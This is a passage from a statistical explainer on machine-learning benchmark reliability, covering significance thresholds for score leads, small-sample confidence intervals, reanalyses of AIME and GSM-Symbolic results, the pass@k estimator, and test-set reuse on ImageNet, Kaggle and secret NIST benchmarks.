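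Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly reduced crashes, and the success rate did not change significantly. Beyond that point, the success rate rose faster than crashes declined, because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory. A generous limit therefore changes what the test measures, and neither a strict nor a generous limit is the correct one. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processors and memory for each task in version 4.0.

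Whether such differences count as bias or as noise depends on the estimand. If the aim is to know how a model does with one particular prompt, then a score obtained with another prompt is biased. If the aim is to know how it does with any reasonable prompt, then the prompt is one more random draw. Messing takes the second view. In simplified form, with N questions and V prompts, the variance of the average score is

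σ²_question/N + σ²_prompt/V

With a single prompt, adding questions does not shrink the second term, so the usual intervals become less trustworthy as the benchmark grows. The size of that term varies widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt effects made up under 3% of the variance. In two applications that used language models as graders, disagreement between graders added to the error, and the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

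### What a two-point lead supports

Wang's rule of thumb gives an estimate of the smallest lead that is significant at the 5% level. The figures below are for two models near 70% accuracy, with independent questions, one answer per question and a paired comparison.

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest significant lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 11.1 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.0 |
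| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.0 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.8 |

Detecting a lead of two points takes about 2,000 questions. This roughly agrees with *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, which describes a gap of this size on a few thousand questions as often within the noise. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists only 66 tasks in the benchmark's current version, so a single task is worth about 1.5 points.

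Power is low for leads this small. If one model really is two points better, a single run of each on SWE-bench Verified has only about a 16% chance of showing a significant difference. A result in the better model's favour is significant only if the observed lead is at least four points, twice the true lead.

Running each model ten times on those 500 tasks reduces the prediction noise in the gap to about 0.65 points, which makes a two-point lead good evidence that the leading model has the higher benchmark accuracy. For a claim about software problems in general, the analyst must also include the data noise that remains after pairing. Estimating that noise requires the results for each task, not only the totals.

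These thresholds apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. A leaderboard with four models has six pairs, and when Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, at least one pair appeared to differ significantly 19% of the time. Among the six models on MMLU-Pro, 5 of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level, but only 3 still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. The most borderline gap, 3.8 points, was significant under the corrected paired test but narrowly missed significance under the mixed model.

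Even when the lead is large enough, both models must have been tested with the same settings. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks until the configurations are documented and the same for both models. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and the leading commercial products to measure what the best systems can do. A two-point lead on a standard scaffold can show that one model is better on that scaffold, but it is a weak guide for a company that plans to use a different one, because changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points.

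## Small tests, where large-sample error bars fail

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that researchers also use to test language models, has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. GSM-Symbolic, a study that many readers took as evidence that language models cannot reason, compared scores on 100 arithmetic word problems with scores on altered copies of them. With so few questions, the sampling noise is large, and the usual error bar understates it. The results in both cases may also be biased, which a better error bar does not correct.

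### A perfect score on 30 problems

The central limit theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee that a normal curve approximates the distribution of scores well at n = 30. The fit depends on the true accuracy. The distribution is roughly symmetric when the true accuracy is near 50%, but lopsided at 95%, because a score can exceed the true value by only 5 points but can fall far below it.

If a model solves all 30 problems, the observed score p̂ is 1 and the usual 95% interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) with z = 1.96, has zero width. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets a perfect score on 21% of such tests (0.95³⁰), and each time the interval contains only 100% and misses the true accuracy. Across all possible scores for this model, the interval contains the true accuracy 78% of the time.

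The *Wilson interval* avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate value p instead of from the observed score. It keeps every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). Solving that quadratic gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect score, the lower end of the Wilson interval simplifies to n/(n + z²), or 30/(30 + 1.96²) = 88.6%. For the model with 95% accuracy, the Wilson interval contains the true accuracy 94% of the time.

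The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. If the model solved x problems, the lower end is the accuracy at which x or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the accuracy at which x or fewer would. For 30 out of 30, the lower end is the p for which p³⁰ = 0.025, or 88.4%. The interval's coverage is at least 95% whatever the true accuracy, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

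A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the accuracy and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution after x correct answers out of n is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution. For 30 correct out of 30, the lower end satisfies p³¹ = 0.025, so it is 88.8%.

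| Method | 30 of 30 correct | 29 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 100% to 100% | 90.2% to 103.1% |
| Wilson | 88.6% to 100% | 83.3% to 99.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 88.4% to 100% | 82.8% to 99.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 88.8% to 99.9% | 83.3% to 99.2% |

The three alternatives differ by about half a point, so which one is used matters much less than avoiding the ordinary formula. Bowyer and colleagues found both of that formula's faults, zero-width intervals and limits outside the possible range, in published results from a 20-question tool-use test and one 15-problem half of the 2025 AIME.

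### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by drawing 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and simulating 200 tests for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% even on the smaller tests.

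Most of that shortfall comes from tests where the model gets every answer right or every answer wrong. If true accuracies are uniformly distributed, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely on a 100-question test, so 2 in 101 tests end this way. Their intervals have zero width and always miss the true accuracy, which accounts for about 2 of the 2.5 missing points. With 30 questions the share is 2 in 31, which by itself limits coverage to 93.5%. For a model that scores around 50% on 100 questions, the interval is therefore much more reliable than the average coverage suggests.

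The bootstrap performed poorly too. Resampling 30 correct answers can only produce 30 correct answers, so it also gives a perfect score an interval of zero width.

When questions came in groups, neither the ordinary standard error nor the clustered one gave the right coverage on small tests. The clustered formula has to estimate how strongly scores within a group move together, and a handful of groups provides little information about that. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy reached nominal coverage at every size tested. In paired comparisons of two models, all the non-Bayesian intervals tested had too little coverage on small tests. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score and Bayesian intervals for comparisons.

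The simulations favour the Bayesian methods because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the distribution used as the Bayesian interval's prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally no lower than the ordinary interval's, which is a weaker result. The Wilson interval's performance is better evidence because it uses no prior.

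Little of this conflicts with Miller's advice on designing evaluations. Both papers recommend reporting error bars on every result, pairing the two models' answers in the analysis, and accounting for grouped questions. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They replace the interval formula for small tests but decline to name an exact size at which the ordinary formula becomes safe. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, the ordinary interval for Dreadnought's score of 86.7% runs from 81.5% to 91.9%, and the Wilson interval runs from 80.7% to 91.1%, a shift of less than a percentage point. The correction to Miller is more serious for grouped questions, because the ordinary formula then needs a large number of groups, and a test with thousands of questions may have only a few.

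A larger set of simulations supports some of these recommendations and revises another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested interval methods on samples of 15 to 100, using artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results. The findings determined the defaults in evalstats, a software library that chooses a method based on the type and amount of data. For a single score based on right-or-wrong answers, it uses the Wilson interval. For a paired difference, it uses a method by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and ran much faster.

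The Bonett-Price method adds one imaginary question that only model A answers correctly and one that only model B does. If a and b are the numbers of questions that only A or only B answered correctly, it sets p_A = (a + 1)/(n + 2) and p_B = (b + 1)/(n + 2), and the interval is

p_A − p_B ± z√[(p_A + p_B − (p_A − p_B)²)/(n + 2)]

Suppose two models solve the same 28 of 30 problems. The ordinary paired interval for the difference has zero width, while this one is plus or minus 8.7 points.

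Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals on tests with fewer than 100 questions. For paired right-or-wrong data, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage even at 100 questions. The library reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 questions, a cutoff that is partly a judgement call.

### Ten runs of the same exam

Evaluators often run a small test several times. Each run uses a different *seed*, the number that starts the random generator, so the model samples different answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on the 2024 AIME and two other mathematics tests. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since independent answers to 30 fixed problems cannot have a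 true standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Even a standard deviation of 5 points makes a single run a poor basis for comparing models, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

They then retested models whose developers had claimed gains from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. Nine of these started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open model that averaged 28.7% on the 2024 exam. LIMR started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows the gain of five models over their starting points, with one standard error calculated from the published spread of ten runs.

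| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 ± 2.4 | −1.0 ± 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 1.7 ± 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 4.7 ± 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 8.0 ± 2.1 |
| LIMR | 10.0 ± 1.6 | −0.9 ± 1.6 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the gain on AIME disappeared in the retest. Of the nine models, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a robust improvement only in DeepScaleR. Gains from training on worked solutions from larger models were more robust. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored about 18 points higher on both exams than the model it started from.

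Part of their argument is too strict. They infer that the new models are not significantly better because the gains lie within the spread of the starting model's results across seeds. But that spread describes single runs, and the results being compared are averages of ten, whose standard error is only about a third as large. STILL-3's gain on the 2024 exam is 2.6 standard errors, which is significant as a single comparison but not after correcting for nine comparisons.

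LIMR's gain on the 2024 exam is more than six standard errors, so prediction noise cannot explain it, but the gain disappeared on the next year's exam. The researchers attribute such reversals to overfitting, because developers had tuned their methods to the older problems. Overfitting would be a bias, so more runs of the 2024 exam would not reduce it. Data noise may also contribute, because each exam has only 30 problems. The starting model scored 28.7%, and with ten runs the 95% interval is about ±3 points for its accuracy on these problems, but about ±14 points for its accuracy on problems of this kind.

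### The reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, and many models have probably seen its test questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these test questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They ran the resulting 50 tests of 100 questions on 25 models. They reported that scores varied noticeably between tests, that most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and that both effects grew when they made the questions harder. They hypothesised that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data.

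Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov checked these claims in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). The variation between tests was no larger than chance would produce. Gemma2-9B, for example, averaged 79%, and its best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Scores on independent draws of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18. The observed range is smaller because all 50 tests used the same 100 templates, so differences in difficulty between templates did not add to it. The binomial formula also predicts greater variation on harder questions, since the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which rises from 0.09 at 90% accuracy to 0.24 at 60%.

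As evidence of a decline, Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that the original score was often more than one standard deviation from the centre of the 50 new scores, and above the centre for 21 of the 25 models. One standard deviation is a weak criterion, because chance puts a score that far above the centre about 16% of the time. The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis used Fisher's exact test, which works directly with the counts and does not assume a normal distribution. At the 5% level, three models did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), one did significantly better (Llama3-8b), and 21 showed no significant difference.

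Two of those four results are doubtful. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models. They found a fall of 0.3 points for Gemma-7b, compared with the published fall of 24.4, and a fall of 7.6 for Llama3-8b, compared with the published rise of 13.6. Each model's published score and standard deviation on the new versions are identical to those of its instruction-tuned counterpart, which suggests a copying error.

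The 21 non-significant results are weak evidence that those models did not decline. The original score rests on only 100 questions, and Fisher's test ignores the pairing between a question and its variants. For a model near 80%, the test had only about a 17% chance of detecting a true drop of 4 points. Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model that accounts for the shared templates. Eight of their 20 models had significant drops, but only Phi-2's 20-point drop remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, 19 of the 20 scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points.

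Chance could produce a pattern this consistent, because the models all answered the same 100 original questions. If the numbers in those questions happened to be easy, every model benefited at once. The reanalysis also tested the models jointly, using two sets of seven chosen to be reasonably unrelated, and found weak evidence of a decline (p = 0.047 and 0.078). Even unrelated models are affected by the same noise when they answer the same questions.

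The templates also probably introduce a bias that generating more versions would not reduce. In the paper's example, the child in the original question has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it could never reproduce that question. Models make more arithmetic errors with larger numbers. The reanalysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, had an 87% chance of getting all three of that question's sums right with numbers near the original ones, and an 82% chance with the template's. The model's reported drop across all the questions was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the same change in numbers lowered the estimated chance by less than a point.

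Mirzadeh and colleagues say their ranges closely match the originals and stay within what the models can calculate. But Długosz and colleagues compared all the numbers in the two sets and found a clear shift towards larger values. After they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Harder arithmetic may have caused those four drops, but the adjustment could also have removed significance by making the estimates less precise.

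Sampling variation does not explain the study's most striking result. In a further set of questions, the researchers added an irrelevant remark, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and the reanalysis found a significant drop for every model. The significance test cannot establish whether such a mistake shows an inability to reason, which is a question of construct validity.

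### Pass@k, a bias that algebra removes

Small samples can bias an estimate even when every question is sound and every answer is marked correctly. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Researchers often use it for programming tasks, where software can check each attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The obvious estimate from n attempts with c successes puts c/n in place of p. With 10 attempts, 1 success and k = 5, this plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced HumanEval in 2021, used a different formula:

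1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 126 of them leave out the single success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The formula is unbiased because any five of ten independent attempts are also five independent attempts, so the share of groups of five that contain a success equals pass@5 on average.

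The plug-in formula is too low on average because of Jensen's inequality. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ bends downward when k is at least 2, so an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Although c/n is itself an unbiased estimate of p, the errors no longer cancel after the transformation:

E[1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose p is 10%, so that pass@5 is 41%. Over repeated sets of ten attempts, the plug-in estimate averages 35% and the unbiased one 41%. In sets with exactly one success, the plug-in estimate is correct and the unbiased one is 9 points too high. But both formulas give zero for the 35% of sets with no success, so an estimator can average 41% only by exceeding 41% in some of the other sets.

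Adding more problems of the same difficulty doesn't reduce the plug-in formula's 6-point bias, because each problem contributes the same error on average. More attempts per problem reduce the bias, to about 0.7 points with 100 attempts. The unbiased formula removes it with as few as five attempts per problem, although the estimate for a single problem remains very noisy.

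## ImageNet and the reuse of test sets

Reusing a test set can bias scores. The size of the bias depends on how researchers reacted to earlier scores, which hardly anyone records, so it can't be corrected exactly, as the bias in the plug-in formula for pass@k can. ImageNet is the best-known case. Its validation set has 50,000 photographs with public labels. Researchers have published hundreds of results on it and run many more evaluations that they never reported. The standard error of one score on a set this large is only about 0.2 percentage points, so sampling noise is less of a concern than how much years of reuse have raised the scores.

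### How a score loses its independence

Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains how a model can come to depend on the test data even if nobody trains on them. A team submits a model, sees its score, and keeps the latest change if the score rose or drops it if the score fell. The next model therefore depends on the test examples, and its score is no longer an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on new data.

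The damage is small if researchers fix all their models before they see any scores. For a single model tested on n examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error. Adding up these chances for k models gives

P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives √(log(40k)/(2n)), which is of order √(log k/n). With 50,000 images, ε is 0.6 percentage points for one model, 1.0 for a thousand models and 1.3 for a million.

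If each model can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the error can grow to order √(k/n). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no skill at prediction. The attacker submits k random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority vote of the kept lists on each example.

Suppose the test has 4,000 labels and the attacker submits 1,000 lists. The best single list will score about 52.6% by luck. Each kept list is right on slightly more than half of the test labels, and the vote combines about 500 of these small advantages. The vote scores about 61% on the test, but still only 50% on new data. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

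A larger test set reduces this bias, but would not reduce the bias of a grader who always gives five points too many. However, a popular benchmark usually keeps the same n for years while k grows.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One remedy is to limit what each score reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give an algorithm called Thresholdout, which lets analysts do anything they like with the training data but controls their access to the holdout set. For each model, it works as follows:

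1. Compute the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, report the training score.
3. If they differ by more, report the holdout score plus a small random number, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The threshold also varies slightly at random. If it is about 2 points, the analyst receives the answer 90% for a model that scores 90% on the training set and 89% on the holdout set. For a model that scores 90% and 80%, the analyst receives an answer near 80% and can see that the model is overfitted.

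In the first case, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout data. In the second, the random number hides the influence of any single example, so the analyst can't tailor the next model to particular examples. This property is a form of *differential privacy*, a method for protecting personal data. According to Hardt, the number of times analysts can use the holdout set grows roughly as the square of its size. This rate can't be improved much. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can stay accurate on more than about n² adaptive queries to a holdout set of n examples.

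Thresholdout is less attractive for modern neural networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly. Their training and holdout scores therefore nearly always differ by more than the threshold, and nearly every query uses up some of the budget.

The Ladder avoids the n² limit by giving an accurate estimate only for the best model so far, which is enough for a leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point, and computes each submitted model's error rate on the test set. If the error rate is more than η below the team's best published error, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again. For example, if a team has a published error of 20% and submits a model with an error of 19.6%, it sees 20% again. If the model's error is 18.7%, the team sees 19%.

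This works because a team can improve its reported score only about 1/η times, or 100 times if η is one percentage point. Every other submission returns a number the team already knew. This limits the number of possible histories, so the argument for models fixed in advance applies to all the models that could appear in any of them. With a suitable η, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions. No method can guarantee an error below order √(log k/n).

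Since the best η is hard to know in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step from the data, requiring an improvement of at least one standard error of the paired difference. In their simulation of the attack, this version had only a small bias. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, the ranking barely changed. This shows that the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest. The original leaderboard showed little overfitting, so the result is not evidence that the contest needed the Ladder. The guarantee weakens if one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

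### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

ImageNet had neither protection. Most researchers developed and tested their models on the same validation set, which makes ImageNet a test of what happens without such protections. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and ran existing models on them.

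The difference between a model's error on the old test set S and on the new one S′ has three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here D is the distribution behind the old test set and D′ the one behind the new set. The first part is the *adaptivity gap*, the bias from reuse. The second is the *distribution gap*, which arises if the new images are harder or easier than the old ones. The third is sampling noise, at most about 1 percentage point for the 10,000 new ImageNet images.

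To keep the distribution gap small, the researchers repeated the original procedures as closely as possible. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original dataset, and two of them labelled the images using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out those that matched a given label. The share of workers who pick an image is its *selection frequency*. The researchers also measured this for some of the original images, then chose ten new images per class with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the originals.

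Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some examples, with ranks among all the models tested.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
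| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each additional point on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, so models that scored higher on the old test lost less on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because their developers had more earlier scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause, but they acknowledge that this argument can't rule out a form of overfitting that contributes about equally to every model's drop.

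Their other experiment shows how sensitive accuracy is to the choice of images. They built two more test sets from the same candidates: one of images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and one of the images selected most often in each class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the first, 2.1 points higher on the second, and 11.8 points lower on the matched set. This 14-point range is about as wide as the range among all the convolutional networks (the standard image classifiers of the period) after AlexNet.

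### The bias in the replication

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matched set was harder than the original, although it was meant to be equally easy. The matched set's creators had typically estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers. An image that 60% of all workers would select gets at least eight votes out of ten about 17% of the time, which makes it seem clearer than it is. Underestimates also occur, but the Flickr candidates probably included many more doubtful images than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs. A high estimate was therefore more likely to be an overestimate for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image.

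Each reading was unbiased, but using noisy readings to choose images introduced bias. The same thing happens when a developer uses noisy test scores to choose a model.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model. They assume the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. With m workers per image, the matched set is a mixture, with a share m/(m + α + β) from the ImageNet distribution and the rest from the unfiltered candidates. If α and β are both 2, ten workers per image give shares of 71% and 29%. Asking more workers about each image increases the ImageNet share, but collecting more images doesn't change it.

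They then collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the earlier votes the new images had been 2 points higher. Repeating the matching on the earlier votes with five workers per image instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

To correct the drop, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals. With the new votes, this reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained, because even 40 votes give a noisy estimate of a selection frequency. The *jackknife* estimates this bias by recomputing the result with one observation left out at a time. Using it reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it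 to 3.6, with an uncertainty of ±1.5, compared with ±1.0 for the original 11.7.

The last figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the jackknife relies on different assumptions and also attributes more than half of the drop to the choice of images. The remaining few points could come from adaptive overfitting, other differences between the images, or differences between workers that the correction does not account for.

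The correction also weakens part of the case against overfitting. Each point gained on the old test set now corresponds to a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, down from 1.13 ± 0.05. Later models therefore no longer have a clear advantage on the new images, though they have no clear disadvantage either.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

A cleaner test would draw the old and new examples from exactly the same distribution. Kaggle's competitions usually do this by randomly splitting the test set into a public part, which determines the scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. Because the split is random, the difference between public and private scores measures only overfitting and noise.

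Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences were within 2 points of zero and were positive about as often as negative. Five competitions had larger gaps. One did not have a truly random split, and the other four had very little independent data. One of these four had about 4,000 examples, but they came from brain recordings of only seven people.

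The most popular of these contests received 35,247 submissions on a public set of 249,344 examples. With that many submissions, the majority-vote attack could have added about 8 points to a random guesser's score on yes-or-no labels. But the public and private scores agreed closely, even among the top 10% of submissions. In some other contests, the top submissions showed signs of overfitting, but typically of less than 1 point.

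In most of the four largest accuracy contests, a stricter analysis found more large gaps than chance would produce. But with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they say a firm recommendation would need broader investigation.

Kaggle may be a favourable case because it limits how often teams can submit and picks winners by their private scores, which gives participants a reason not to overfit the public one. Researchers who report benchmark results are usually not judged on a private score.

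### Why rankings survive

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that rankings, not accuracy numbers, are "the primary scientific export" of machine learning benchmarks. Popular models rank largely the same on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

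Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can fall while the ranking stays the same. Each image has a difficulty, and each classifier has a skill s. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers every accuracy but leaves the order unchanged. The model also suggests comparing the drops after applying the inverse of Φ to each accuracy. On that scale, AlexNet lost 0.31 and PNASNet 0.36, so the two fell by similar amounts despite the years of test set reuse between them. The difference is worth about 1.5 points of accuracy for PNASNet, which leaves room for a little extra overfitting in the later model but not for ten points of it.

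There are several possible reasons why reuse did so little harm, and the experiments don't determine which is correct. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without meaning to, if they pay attention only to results well above the previous best. Recht and colleagues suggest that the models people tested may have been too similar for their errors to differ much, and they found that convolutional networks shared many of their mistakes on CIFAR-10. The number of classes may also matter, since a random guess among 1,000 labels is rarely right and its score reveals little.

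Random sampling explains about 1 point of the 11-point drop in accuracy between the old and new ImageNet tests, and most of the rest came from a systematic difference in the images. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) therefore gives the wrong reason for ImageNet when it goes further than Hardt and calls specific accuracy numbers "essentially meaningless" because small random fluctuations easily change them. An accuracy of 83% is a precise estimate for photographs chosen the way ImageNet's were, but a poor one for photographs chosen even slightly differently. The evidence supports the claim that PNASNet is better than AlexNet, but it can't settle whether either is as good as a person, or how to rank close rivals like PNASNet and NASNet, which were 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied on the new one.

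### Language models and unknown training data

Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. The image classifiers mostly learned from the same training set, so a difference in score reflected a difference in method. Developers of language models train on huge collections of web text, which outsiders can't inspect or control. One model may have seen much more material resembling the test than another. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam.

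The most direct form of this problem is contamination with the test questions. Suppose two models would each answer 60% of new questions correctly, but one has seen a fifth of the test and gets 95% of those questions right. That model will score 67%. On a test with 5,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the 7-point lead looks conclusive, and it would look even more conclusive on a larger test with the same share of leaked questions. A harder set of images lowered every classifier's score, but contamination raises only the scores of models that saw the questions, so it can change the ranking.

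Researchers can look for contamination by testing models on newer questions, but the results are hard to interpret. LIMR's gain on the 2024 AIME, for example, disappeared on the 2025 exam, which could be due to leaked questions, overfitting or data noise. A new test reveals contamination only if it is as difficult as the old one, and the altered copies of GSM8K probably were not. The ImageNet replication shows that even a careful attempt to match difficulty can easily fail.

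Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all of them are equally well prepared. This changes the estimand to which model is best after fine-tuning, but a customer who plans to use a model as sold may care more about its accuracy without fine-tuning. Hardt also describes a second problem, which fine-tuning doesn't solve. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the leading ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

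Another remedy is to keep the questions secret. Scale AI did this with DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with a centre at NIST. The company's head of policy told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests. He gave no measurement of the effect, and his company has a commercial interest in new tests.

NIST launched a broader programme of secret tests in July 2026, called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models for NIST to run on them. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard that gives a measure of uncertainty with each score. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST warns against expecting results on so few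 tasks to carry over to new ones. It aims eventually to cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas.

Secrecy keeps the questions out of the training data, but it doesn't prevent adaptive reuse. A developer can still submit a model, see its score and return with a revised version, as a Kaggle team can. The road map for AITE sets no limit on how often a developer can do this, and it does not mention the Ladder or any similar restriction on the scores NIST reports.

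## Learning methods compared over a few training runs

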